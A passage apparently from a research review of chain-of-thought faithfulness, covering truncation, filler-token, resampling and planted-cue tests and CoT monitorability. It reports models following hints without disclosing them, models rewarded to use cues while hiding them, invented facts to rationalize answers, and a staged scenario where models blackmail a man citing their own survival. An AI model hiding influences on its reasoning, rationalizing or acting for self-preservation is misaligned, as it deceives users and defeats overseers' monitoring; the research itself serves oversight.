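so 0 means that the alteration never changed the answer. The published scores are weighted averages over chains of different lengths.

| Question set | AOC, truncation | AOC, mistakes | Accuracy without a chain (%) | Accuracy with a chain (%) |
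|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logical reading) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (exams) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 | 63 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
| ARC Challenge (science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 | 90 |
| ARC Easy (science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

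Writing a chain changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, an algebra set, and less than 10% of the time on the three easy science sets. On LogiQA, the chain often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one point. A gain in accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much the model relies on its steps.

The scores are low partly because the model's accuracy with and without a chain limits how often its answers can differ. On ARC Easy, the model was right 96% of the time in both cases, so the two sets of answers could differ on at most about 8% of questions, even if the model had worked out every answer in the chain.

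Paraphrasing made almost no difference to accuracy, which is evidence against a hidden code in the wording. The researchers reworded only the beginnings of chains because the last sentences usually state the answer. Dots didn't improve accuracy on any of the eight sets and slightly lowered it on two. This agrees with the result of Wei and colleagues' test with a row of dots a year earlier.

Lanham and colleagues also compared how often a chain changed the answer in models of different sizes. On seven of the eight sets, the chain changed the answer more often for a model with 13 billion parameters than for one with 175 billion. On addition problems with 2 to 16 numbers, the chain changed fewer answers as the model got larger or the problem got easier. The larger models needed the chain less, which is what we would expect if a larger model can do more of the work before it writes anything.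 Lanham and colleagues describe the larger models as less faithful, but a model can give an accurate account of a sum even if it could have done the sum without writing.

A changed answer is also ambiguous. A model that always repeated the number in the last line of its chain would look highly dependent on the chain in these tests, even if the earlier lines had nothing to do with how it got that number. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent way to see the model's internal reasoning. They designed each test to rule out one kind of unfaithfulness, not to establish that a chain is faithful.

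The way a model breaks up a question also affects how much it relies on the steps. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) applies the truncation and mistake tests to several prompting methods and reports that inserted mistakes changed the most answers under factored decomposition, which splits the question into subquestions.

### Computation over meaningless tokens

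The filler result has not held up in newer models. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) gave the first sign that it might not, using a small model trained for the purpose. The task, called 3SUM, is to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both end in 0. The number of possible triples grows with the cube of the list's length, while one attention layer can compare only pairs.

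Dots can help because each one gives the model another position at which to compute. Pfau and colleagues describe a solution in which the model adds up one pair of items at each dot. In the next layer, it searches at each dot for a third item that would complete the sum, and at the final token it checks whether any search succeeded. Their four-layer model solved 3SUM perfectly with dots but failed without them, even after five times as many training steps.

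The model learned to do this only because its training included written chains that listed the pair sums, mixed with versions in which dots replaced the chain. Chains whose later steps depended on earlier ones, as in ordinary reasoning, did not teach it to use the dots. Because the model processes all the dots in parallel, even a polynomial number of them can't take it beyond TC⁰, the theoretical limit for a single pass.

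Pfau and colleagues thought that the commercial models of early 2024 were unlikely to benefit from filler. In December 2025, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reported that many newer models did. The test forced a model to answer immediately, but first gave it filler such as "1 2 3 …". *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found the effect in open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot's Kimi series, and *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compared 13 models on arithmetic. Some of their results:

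| Model and task | Filler | Accuracy without (%) | Accuracy with (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, competition math | Varied | 45 | 51 |
| DeepSeek V3, two-fact addition | 50 dots | 21.1 | 24.1 |
| Kimi K2, two-fact addition | 50 counting tokens | 27.3 | 35.6 |
| Kimi K2.5, systems of equations | 25 counting tokens | 28.7 | 45.8 |
| GPT-5.5, four-digit multiplication | Counting to 100 | 98.5 | 100 |

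In the comparison of 13 models, Gemini 3 Flash and the Claude Opus models gained the most, while GLM-5 showed no significant gain. Comparisons between models are unreliable, because some companies don't let a user write the beginning of the model's reply. In the test above, Kimi K2.5 wrote its own filler in 71% of attempts, and its scores with filler count only those attempts.

Filler placed before the question didn't help in *Reading Between the Dots*, so the gain doesn't come just from a longer prompt. The model can apparently use the extra positions only when they come after the question. These gains are mostly modest, and they don't show that models do the same thing while writing ordinary sentences. But they mean that part of a chain's benefit could come from computation that isn't written in it, which the 2023 results had seemed to rule out.

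*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) turns the filler test into a score for single questions. It replaces the whole chain with one "..." and counts the original chain as faithful if the answer changes. It uses only one "..." because earlier work had found that repeated filler gives less reliable measurements. The score has the same weakness as Lanham and colleagues' comparison of model sizes. It counts an accurate chain as unfaithful if the question is easy enough for the model to reach the same answer without it.

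### Resampling instead of editing

An unchanged answer doesn't show that the model made no use of its chain. The model may have corrected the mistake, or worked out the missing step again from the question. The edited text may also be unlike anything the model would write, so the test may reveal little about how the model normally uses a chain. Both problems get worse with reasoning models, whose long chains contain many checks and repetitions.

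Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, avoided hand-edited text. They cut a chain just before a given sentence and let the model continue 100 times, then compared the answers with those from 100 continuations that kept the sentence. Many of the new continuations begin by saying much the same thing, so the researchers counted only those that began with a sentence of different meaning. The importance of sentence S is then

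importance(S) = D[p(A′ | T differs from S) ‖ p(A)],

where A is the answer with S in place, A′ is the answer after a replacement sentence T, and D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. D[p ‖ q] = Σ p log(p/q), summed over the possible answers, and it is zero when the two distributions are the same.

Bogdan and colleagues applied both truncation and resampling to 20 chains by a 14-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output. Calculations had the largest effect when they truncated the chain after each sentence and forced an answer, but sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt mattered more when they resampled.

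For example, one of their problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 needs only three bits. Suppose the model then proposed converting the number to decimal as a check. If forced to answer at that point, it would probably still say 20, so truncation would show no effect from the proposal. Resampling would show whether the model went on to find its mistake more often with the proposal than without it. The 20 chains came from ten problems, chosen because the model solved them between 25% and 75% of the time, so the ranking of sentence types may not hold elsewhere.

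In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) measured how much the two objections matter. They used a staged scenario in which four reasoning models sometimes blackmail a man over an affair, and inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into the models' chains. Sentences written by hand or taken from another chain had little effect on how often the models blackmailed him. Sentences with the same meaning that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. The older tests with inserted mistakes may therefore have underestimated how much models depend on their chains.

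The difference was smaller in the text right after the insertion. Handwritten sentences shifted the model's plan 65% of the time and the model's own sentences 67%, although the handwritten ones had no effect more than twice as often (25% against 11%). Models probably often acknowledged the handwritten sentence and later returned to their original plan.

Because a removed step can reappear later, Macar and colleagues kept resampling until a sentence's content stayed out of the rest of the chain. They call the number of attempts this takes the sentence's resilience. Statements of a plan were hard to remove, and removing them had large effects. Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them barely changed whether the model chose blackmail, even though they read like its motive. However, the chains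 in which an idea never returns are a selected group and may differ from the rest in other ways.

### Judged and measured importance

People and monitoring programs usually have only one chain to read, not hundreds of resampled ones. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether a reader can tell from the text which steps mattered. They borrowed a measure from reinforcement learning called advantage. Let V(s) be the probability that the model will reach its original answer from the text so far, s, and let Q(s, a) be the same probability after it adds step a. Then

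A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

In one geometry solution, the model wrote two sentences about a possible error that look equally important on the page. The first was about the problem setup, and the probability didn't change. The second was about the coordinates of one point, where the model found a wrong sign, which raised the probability from about 52% to 94%.

Du and colleagues estimated these probabilities from 50 continuations at every step of math solutions by small Qwen3 models. They called a step consequential if it moved the probability by more than 10 points in either direction. Only about 2% of the steps in the smallest model's solutions qualified, and fewer when its reasoning mode was on.

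They then asked other models to pick out the consequential steps. The measured labels are noisy, so they estimated the highest score any judge could be expected to reach. The best judge without special training, Qwen3.6-27B, reached about a ninth of that score on one group of problems and a sixth on another. Training the judges helped, mainly on solutions with wrong answers. When the trained judges flagged only the top 0.5% of steps, 55 to 60% of the flagged steps were consequential in wrong solutions, but only 8 to 16% were in correct ones. Wrong solutions may be easier to judge partly because the consequential step is often the one that states the final answer.

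A step can have low advantage and still be necessary. Suppose a model always solves the Max problem by writing that Max is a tumpus, then a lorpus, then not red. Its chance of answering "no" is 100% from the start, so every step has an advantage of zero, even if the model would fail without them. Du and colleagues make this point using a logical expression, and it also applies to another of their findings. With reasoning on, the smallest model was likely to reach the right answer from the first step in 61% of its solutions, compared with 24% with reasoning off. They describe such problems as "effectively solved before the response begins", but the model still had the whole chain to write, so it may not have had the answer yet, even though it would reliably find it.

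### Following information from prompt to answer

The tests so far measure different things under the name of faithfulness. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, separate three of them. Call the prompt P, the chain C and the answer A. In a faithful response, what matters in the prompt should reach the answer through the chain, P → C → A, without a shortcut straight from P to A. That gives three requirements:

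- **Sufficiency.** The chain determines the answer. Formally, H(A | C), the uncertainty that remains about the answer once we know the chain, is low.
- **Completeness.** The chain contains everything in the prompt that affects the answer. Formally, I(P; A | C), the further information that the prompt gives about the answer once we know the chain, is close to zero. (This differs from the completeness of a written proof, discussed earlier.)
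- **Necessity.** The answer depends causally on the chain, so changing the chain changes the answer.

The model in the earlier example writes a perfect proof about Max but answers by matching "red" with "no". Its chain can meet the first two requirements and still fail on necessity. A chain fails on completeness if it leaves out a planted cue that changed the answer.

Jia and colleagues measure sufficiency by giving the chain to a separate model and seeing how uncertain it is about the answer. For the other two requirements, they first tried blocking the model's attention, either from the answer to the prompt or from the answer to the chain. They compared the resulting answer probabilities with the normal ones:

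- Direct effect of the prompt = D[p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C)], which should be low.
- Necessity of the chain = D[p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P)], which should be high.

They also used gradients, which measure how strongly the answer would respond to a tiny change in each token's internal representation. A large share of the gradient on the prompt suggests a shortcut, and a large share on the chain suggests that the model depends on its steps.

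Jia and colleagues checked these measures by comparing two models on questions where a planted hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B's chains acknowledged the hint 89.4% of the time, and those of a 14-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output did so 54.3% of the time. The uncertainty and gradient measures also rated Qwen as more faithful, but the necessity measure based on blocked attention ranked the two models in the opposite order. The direct-effect measure became unreliable when a model was nearly certain of its answer, as well-trained models often are. Jia and colleagues therefore rely mainly on gradients. This check is weak because a useless measure would rank two models correctly half the time. The gradient shares are also sums over tokens, which may favor models that write longer chains.

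When attention from the answer to the prompt is blocked, the answer can still attend to the positions where the model wrote the chain. The model attended to the prompt while processing those positions, so its activations there may carry information that never appears in the words, as they must when a model uses a row of dots. Jia and colleagues' p(A | C) therefore depends on more than the text of the chain, and a low direct effect doesn't guarantee that a person reading the text would see what determined the answer.

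## Planting a cue and checking whether the reasoning mentions it

Editing a chain can show that the answer depends on it, but not what the chain leaves out. To look for omissions, researchers need to know at least one thing that influenced the answer. They can plant a cue in the prompt, such as a remark that favors one option, and check whether the chain mentions it.

Suppose researchers ask a model whether Max is red, and it correctly answers "no". They ask again, adding "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is yes", and the model switches to "yes". In its new chain, the model states that Max is a wumpus, a tumpus and a dumpus, and that every dumpus is red. A careful reader would notice that the model invented the last rule, but couldn't tell from the chain that the professor's opinion prompted it.

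### Measuring disclosure

Most tests use multiple-choice questions. Researchers ask each question with and without the cue, keep the cases in which the answer switches to the cued option, and calculate

disclosure rate = (switches in which the chain acknowledges the cue) / (all switches to the cued option).

Papers usually call this ratio a faithfulness rate. "Disclosure rate" is more exact, because the ratio measures only how often the chain mentions one known influence, not whether the rest of the chain is faithful.

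Some switches happen by chance, since a model may answer differently when asked the same question twice. In those cases it has no influence to disclose. The usual correction assumes that chance switches land equally often on every other option. Suppose the questions have n options, a share p of answers switch to the cued option, and a share q switch from one uncued option to another. Those q switches are spread over n − 2 options, so about q/(n − 2) of the answers should reach the cued option by chance. The share of switches that the cue caused is then

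α = 1 − q / ((n − 2)p),

and dividing the disclosure rate by α corrects it. With four options, p = 20% and q = 4%, chance accounts for 2 of the 20 points, so α = 0.9 and a rate of 25% becomes 27.8%.

Chance switches don't always spread evenly across the answer options. In August 2025, *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, from the AI evaluation organization METR, reported asking Claude 3.7 Sonnet the 198 GPQA science questions twice with no cue. The model got 52 questions wrong the first time and answered 16 of those correctly the second time. If a cue points to the correct option, a test may therefore count many ordinary corrections as undisclosed influence. Cues that point to wrong options largely avoid this problem.

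### The first tests

Turpin and colleagues introduced the design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on 13 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. In some prompts the user suggested an answer, and in others the correct option in every worked example was (A). These cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the cued answer, and only one mentioned the cue. The position cue is harder to disclose than a suggestion stated in plain words, because a model might pick up the pattern without being able to describe it.

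Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added six kinds of cue to questions from MMLU and GPQA:

- The user mentions which answer they favor.
- The conversation shows the model having already given that answer.
- A black square marks one option in each worked example and in the question.
- Tags before the question list an answer.
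- A piece of grading code accepts only one answer.
- A message gives the answer and describes it as the result of unauthorized access.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the cue in 25% of the cases where the model followed it, and DeepSeek-R1's did so in 39%. For the unauthorized-access cue, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Chains that left out the cue tended to be longer than chains that acknowledged it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

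The Anthropic researchers also tested whether more reinforcement learning on correct answers would make models mention the cue more often. It did at first, but the rate leveled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA. In another experiment, they rewarded models for choosing the wrong option that a cue pointed to. The models learned to follow the cue almost every time, but in most of the training environments they mentioned it in under 2% of cases.

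These rates are low, but reasoning models seem to disclose cues more often than ordinary models do. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* compared the two types using a cue presented as unethically obtained information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was 43.8 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, and R1's was 32.8 points above DeepSeek-V3's. The study also counts silence about a cue as a failure when the model kept its correct answer. This stricter standard is questionable, since a cue that had no effect doesn't need to appear in an account of the reasoning.

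### Twelve models and two ways of grading

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 openly available reasoning models, using 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA and cues that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the wrong answer in 10,276 of 29,880 attempts with the five cues that added text to the prompt. A sixth cue only moved the wrong answer to the first position and caused 186 switches. The rates below exclude this cue.

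Young graded the chains in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the chain relied on the cue to reach its answer. In the second, a program searched for phrases such as "the professor believes" and counted any match as disclosure. A panel of three other models then judged the chains with no match.

| Disclosure rate (%) | Reliance, judged by Claude | Keywords, then panel | Difference (points) |
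|---|---|---|---|
| **By model** | | | |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9 | 97.6 | +7.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9 | 94.7 | +9.8 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0 | 71.9 | −9.1 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3 | 96.0 | +20.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8 | 94.8 | +20.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1 | 91.2 | +18.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3 | 98.9 | +30.6 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 62.8 | 75.1 | +12.3 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 60.9 | 67.4 | +6.5 |
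| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 56.9 | 80.2 | +23.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3 | 66.5 | +10.2 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7 | 37.1 | −2.6 |
| **By cue** | | | |
| Model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5 | 68.6 | +33.1 |
| Professor's opinion | 53.9 | 97.3 | +43.4 |
| Metadata | 69.9 | 60.4 | −9.5 |
| Expected answer of the grading system | 77.7 | 80.6 | +2.9 |
| Unauthorized access | 79.4 | 88.4 | +9.0 |
| **All five cues** | 69.7 | 82.6 | +12.9 |

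Young concludes that models are least likely to disclose the influence of social pressure, meaning the professor's opinion and an answer they supposedly gave earlier. Only the first grader's results support this. In the second grader's results, the professor's opinion is the cue disclosed most often. The graders most likely differ because the chains nearly always mention the professor but often don't say that the professor's opinion influenced the answer.

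The ranking of the models isn't stable either, although Young describes it as stable. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh under one grader and first under the other, while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think drops from third to ninth. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) examines the same 10,276 cases and argues that a disclosure rate isn't an objective property of a model.

R1's 74.8% is almost double the rate in the Anthropic study. Young's cues were more explicit, and his grader may have been more generous, so the difference doesn't show that R1 had improved.

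Young also searched for the keywords separately in the reasoning and the final reply. They appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning chains but only 28.6% of the replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Young describes this as suppression, but the prompt asked the models to select exactly one answer, and a very short reply has no room for an explanation. Still, anyone who sees only the reply will miss most of these mentions.

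### Later models

In reports published with its 2025 models, Anthropic said this kind of test had become uninformative because the models now seldom followed cues. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a 2026 project at the safety organization Redwood Research, found that models still follow them. An automated research system repeated the Anthropic test on 30 models, the newest of which were Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and all of them followed cues to wrong answers at least some of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the black square on 24% of the eligible questions. The newer Claude models followed cues less often than those in the original study. The GPT-5.6 models were among those that followed cues most often, and they rarely mentioned the cue.

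GPT-5.6's low disclosure is hard to interpret because OpenAI provides only a summary of the model's reasoning, and a cue missing from the summary could be present in the full chain. Anthropic and Google also provide only summaries for the newest Claude models and Gemini.

Every model disclosed cues less often when the cue pointed to the correct answer, with a median gap of 34 points. The gap shrank to 19 after the project dropped questions that the model sometimes got right without a cue, and to 21 when any mention counted as disclosure. A correct cue may help a model find a sound argument, which makes the cue look unnecessary. Young reports a similar result from Cornish and Rogers (2025), who found that on logic puzzles R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

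The Redwood project couldn't reproduce the Anthropic figures for R1. R1 followed wrong cues much less often than Anthropic had reported, and the main grader, Claude Opus 4.8, gave a much higher disclosure rate. An older grader, Claude 3 Opus, gave a disclosure rate close to the published one on the same chains.

One chain they disagreed about shows why grading is difficult. In the question, an 87-year-old patient of sound mind refuses insulin, and the model must choose what the doctor should do. R1's reasoning repeatedly concluded that the doctor should offer insulin and let her refuse. It also mentioned that the grading code accepted a different option, asking a court to appoint a guardian, and discussed choosing that instead. The reasoning ended on letting her refuse, but the reply chose the guardian, justified this partly as protection against liability, and didn't mention the grading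 code. Claude Opus 4.8 counted this as disclosure because the reasoning cited the code, but Claude 3 Opus did not because the reasoning argued against relying on it.

### Contradictory answers with nothing planted

Planted cues are artificial, so low disclosure rates might be weak evidence about ordinary questions. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for undisclosed influences without planting any. They asked whether Lota, Chile has a larger area than Buffalo, New York, and, separately, whether Buffalo has a larger area than Lota, which can't both be true.

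They wrote 7,400 such pairs about places, books, films and other subjects, and sampled 10 chains for each question. They flagged a pair if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 points and the errors went in the direction the model favored across that group of questions. In one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet compared the release dates of two films. It answered yes in 25 of 25 chains with the films in one order and in 23 of 25 with the order reversed, and it gave different dates for the same film to make each answer fit.

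In the first version of the paper, the share of flagged pairs was 19.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 16.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking, 7.0% for ChatGPT-4o and 5.3% for R1. But many of the flagged questions were ambiguous, and a later version reports much lower rates for the stronger models, including 0.49% for ChatGPT-4o and 0.37% for R1. The behavior is therefore real but probably rare in these models, at least on clear questions of this type.

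In the first version, the share of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's pairs that were flagged rose from 3.2% with a limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens to about 7.4% with a limit of 64,000. The model more often declined to answer for lack of information under the lower limit, while under the higher one it sometimes went on to invent reasons for an answer.

Arcuschin and colleagues interpret the contradictions as rationalization, in which a model leans toward yes or no because of how the question is worded and then writes reasoning to support that answer. They acknowledge that the wording might instead change which facts the model recalls, in which case each chain could accurately describe reasoning from a bad fact. The consistent lean within groups of questions favors rationalization, as do signs of the bias inside the model before it starts to reason.

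Neither explanation fits all the flagged pairs. The researchers examined 45 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's pairs by hand and found that 84% included cases where the model gave the same reasoning both times but failed to reverse its yes or no answer. The answer can therefore fail to match the reasoning even without invented facts. In R1, by contrast, 79% of the 29 pairs they examined involved changed facts.

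They also found mistakes that models corrected without acknowledging them. In one problem, a man has eaten 70 bananas and has twice as many left. GPT-4o called the number left y and wrote y = 2 × y, which is true only if y is zero. Two steps later it used y = 2 × 70 = 140 without mentioning the error, so the written steps can't fully explain how it got 140.

### Omissions and false statements

A chain can leave out a cue without containing anything untrue. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that tests with planted cues confuse unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A transformer's computation is spread over many components, so any account of it in a few sentences must leave things out. In the example about Max, the chain uses a false rule, that every dumpus is red. If it had instead weighed real evidence and sided with the professor, it would have been incomplete, but each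 sentence could have been accurate. A disclosure rate counts both chains the same way because neither mentions the cue.

The paper supports this argument with tests on three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. In at least 80% of the cases where a cue changed a model's answer, the chain did not mention the cue. When the researchers replaced these supposedly unfaithful chains with "...", the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings and in up to 60% in one. A separate analysis found that part of a cue's effect on the answer can pass through a chain that never mentions it. The cue changes what the model writes, and the changed text then affects the answer.

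*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* reaches a similar view and suggests that the cue goes unmentioned because sentences in a chain usually help solve the problem, and naming the cue may not do that.

Another experiment in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* is less convincing. The researchers sampled 128 chains per question and estimated the probability that at least one of k chains would mention the cue. If c of the n chains that switched to the cued answer mention it, the estimate is

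1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k chains from n. With the professor cue and k = 16, the result was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B and below 50% for the other two models. For metadata and black squares, extra samples made little difference. The paper takes the rise for the professor cue as evidence that the omissions are a matter of incompleteness. But a model that discloses the cue in only 13% of its chains would also reach 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 89%. A reader normally sees one chain, and the other 15 don't make it any more informative.

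The objection is a good reply to the claim that chains contribute nothing to the model's answer. It is less helpful to readers who want to know why the model chose one answer over another, because the experiment selects cases in which adding the cue changed the choice. Many people read chains for that purpose. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that about a quarter of recent papers using chain-of-thought reasoning also treat it as a way to interpret the model.

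### Cues that take work to use

A model can follow a cue like "the answer is B" in a single pass, without writing out any reasoning, so METR tested whether models reveal cues they can use only by writing out their reasoning.

METR wrote 131 cues. Some stated the answer outright, and others required a calculation, such as counting the characters in a Latin phrase and adding 4,002. METR attached the cues to difficult math problems with whole-number answers. Each model received only problems it had failed in all ten attempts without a cue, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the cue. METR also measured how well each model could solve the cues without writing a chain of thought. The three cues it had copied from Anthropic's tests were trivial for all the models.

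METR then judged the chains by two standards. A chain passed the strict standard only if the model acknowledged using the cue, and passed the relaxed one if it showed every major step of the work. Suppose the cue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". If the model writes that the numbers came from a dream but calculates 8 × 2 = 16 and 16 + 7 = 23, the chain fails the strict standard and passes the relaxed one. If the model writes only that 23 came from divine inspiration, the chain fails both.

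METR found only three responses that plausibly failed the relaxed standard among 21,272 in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 or Qwen3 235B needed a chain of thought to use the cue. Even on difficult cues, when the models wrote out their work, they did not reliably meet the strict standard of saying where it came from.

The written steps were usually enough to reveal that a response had used a cue. OpenAI's o3, given the problem and the chain of thought but not the cue, detected 99.3% of the responses that used one and correctly identified 96.2% of those that didn't. It did almost as well on trivial cues, since a correct answer without supporting steps is suspicious.

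At those error rates, most of the detector's alarms would be false if the behavior were rare. For example, if 100 of 10,000 responses used a cue, the detector would catch about 99 of them and raise about 376 false alarms, roughly four-fifths of the total. METR thinks false alarms would be less common on ordinary prompts and calls the detector a proof of concept.

The setup was also unusual in that METR's prompt labeled the math problem unsolvable and the cue solvable, because the models otherwise often ignored the cues. Expert prompt writers spent 119 hours trying to make the models hide what they were doing, and succeeded on easy cues but not on hard ones. Training a model to hide its work might succeed where prompts failed, but METR did not test this.

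Dhoot (2026), in *LLM CoTs remain monitorable*, repeated an experiment that Emmons and colleagues had run on Google's Gemini and found a similar pattern in 11 more recent models. With simple cues, the models followed the cue without disclosing it more often than expected by chance. The excess ranged from 3 points for GPT-OSS-120B to 38 points for GPT-5.5. With harder cues, it was at most 5 points. One of the harder cues numbers the letters from A = 0 and gives the answer as (X + D) mod 4, which points to option C because 23 + 3 = 26 leaves a remainder of 2.

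The harder cues may have had less effect because the models couldn't decode them in passing, or because working through them in writing made the models less likely to follow them. Dhoot notes that the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Which cues are hard also depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could use a cue that required multiplying large numbers even when they wrote no intermediate steps, while most of the other models needed a chain of thought. As models do more in a single pass, fewer cues will force them to write out their reasoning. So far, though, across all combinations of model and cue type, including those where the model could decode the cue without writing anything, the models left the cue unmentioned less than 30% of the time. The task didn't require them to mention it, so later training could remove this behavior.

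### Prompting and training for disclosure

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tried to make models disclose more. Their method rewards a chain if it allows a second model to predict what the first would have answered without the cue:

1. The model answers a question with a cue and writes a chain, then answers the same question without the cue.
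2. The second model reads the cued question, the chain and the answer, and predicts the uncued answer.
3. If the prediction is wrong, an untrained copy of the first model rewrites the chain to state the cue's influence.
4. Training makes chains that lead to correct predictions more probable and misleading chains less probable.

A model can't succeed by blaming the cue every time, because false confessions also lead to wrong predictions. Hase and Potts score the result with

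G = √(recall × specificity),

where recall is the share of influenced answers that the second model identifies from the chain, and specificity is the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly clears. On SNLI, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, training raised GPT-OSS-120B's recall from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%.

Prompting raised G much less than training did. Hase and Potts asked Qwen3-235B for exhaustive reasoning, gave it Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness, and tried two other instructions. The best prompt described the test and raised G by 11 points, compared with 36 for training. Giving GPT-OSS-120B more reasoning effort made little difference. An earlier training method, which teaches a model to mention cues but doesn't use the prediction test, raised GPT-OSS-120B's G by 5 points, compared with 27 for the new method.

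The gains carried over to new cues and to other sets of questions, with one clear exception:

| G (%) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-235B, MMLU questions** | | |
| Cues that favor an option | 34 | 72 |
| Cues that favor an option, of kinds not used in training | 35 | 70 |
| Cues that count against an option | 53 | 57 |
| **GPT-OSS-20B, trained on MMLU** | | |
| MMLU | 51.0 | 79.1 |
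| ARC (science) | 54.7 | 89.8 |
| ETHICS (everyday moral judgments) | 35.8 | 63.6 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 24.7 | 71.8 |

The exception was cues that argue against an option, such as a code comment marking it as incorrect. Training on these cues produced perfect performance on the training questions but almost no improvement on new ones.

Disclosing the cue's influence doesn't improve the answers. In one question, a woman asks whether she was wrong to eat a donut her husband was saving, and the user suggests that she wasn't. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B agreed and gave its own reasons. After training, it wrote that such behavior is typically judged unacceptable and that it would adjust its response to the user's view, then gave the same answer. Developers can also try to remove the cue's influence by training a model to give the same answer with and without the cue. *Position* (Pres,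 Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews such methods and cites an experiment in which consistency training instead made a model more likely to agree with users.

Hase and Potts also trained models on more varied changes to a question, such as swapping "most" for "least" or asking about a different substance. The predictions improved by only about 2 points, and not at all on MMLU. Training on planted cues didn't help here either. One reason may be that the model can't tell which feature of the question it needs to explain. When the cue appeared only in the version of the question that the second model had to predict, the first model guessed which cue to discuss and often chose the wrong one. The method works best when the influence is visible in the prompt and resembles those in the training data, and an unexpected bias may not meet either condition.

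## Looking inside the model while it reasons

When researchers plant a cue, they know one influence to look for in the chain. For most questions, nobody knows what influenced the answer, and the tests described so far can only infer it from changes in what the model writes. Researchers who have a model's weights can instead examine the computation and compare it with the written steps. Most of this evidence comes from openly available models, because outsiders can't get the weights of other models. The main exception is Anthropic's work on its own model, Claude.

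### Reading activations and changing them

At every layer, a transformer's activations form a list of numbers for each token. In Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, each list has 4,096 numbers. A single number rarely means much, but patterns across many can carry information, such as which class Max belongs to.

A probe is a small classifier that reads one piece of information from the activations. To build one for problems like Max's, researchers would record activations from many problems, label each with the model's final answer, and fit the classifier to some of them. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

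p(yes | h) = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the list of activations, w and b are the fitted weights, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If the probe predicts the answers to new problems before the model has written a step, the activations already contain information about the answer. The model may or may not use that information.

To find out how a model's activations affect its output, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens. In activation patching, they run the model on two versions of a prompt and copy activations from one run into the other. Given "John and Mary went to the park. John passed the bottle to", a model should continue with "Mary". If the first sentence has Anne instead of Mary, it should continue with "Anne". If copying one layer's activations from the Mary run into the Anne run brings back "Mary", those activations carry the name. Researchers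 can also switch off a component (a knockout) or push the activations in a chosen direction (steering).

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) separate two questions that people tend to merge under the word "faithfulness". The first is whether the chain affects the answer, which researchers can test by corrupting the text. The second is whether the model's computation matches what the chain describes, which researchers can test only by looking inside the model. For the model that writes a perfect proof about Max but answers by matching "red" with "no", a probe might find the answer in the activations before the first step, and patching the activations at the word "no" could show that the answer came from there.

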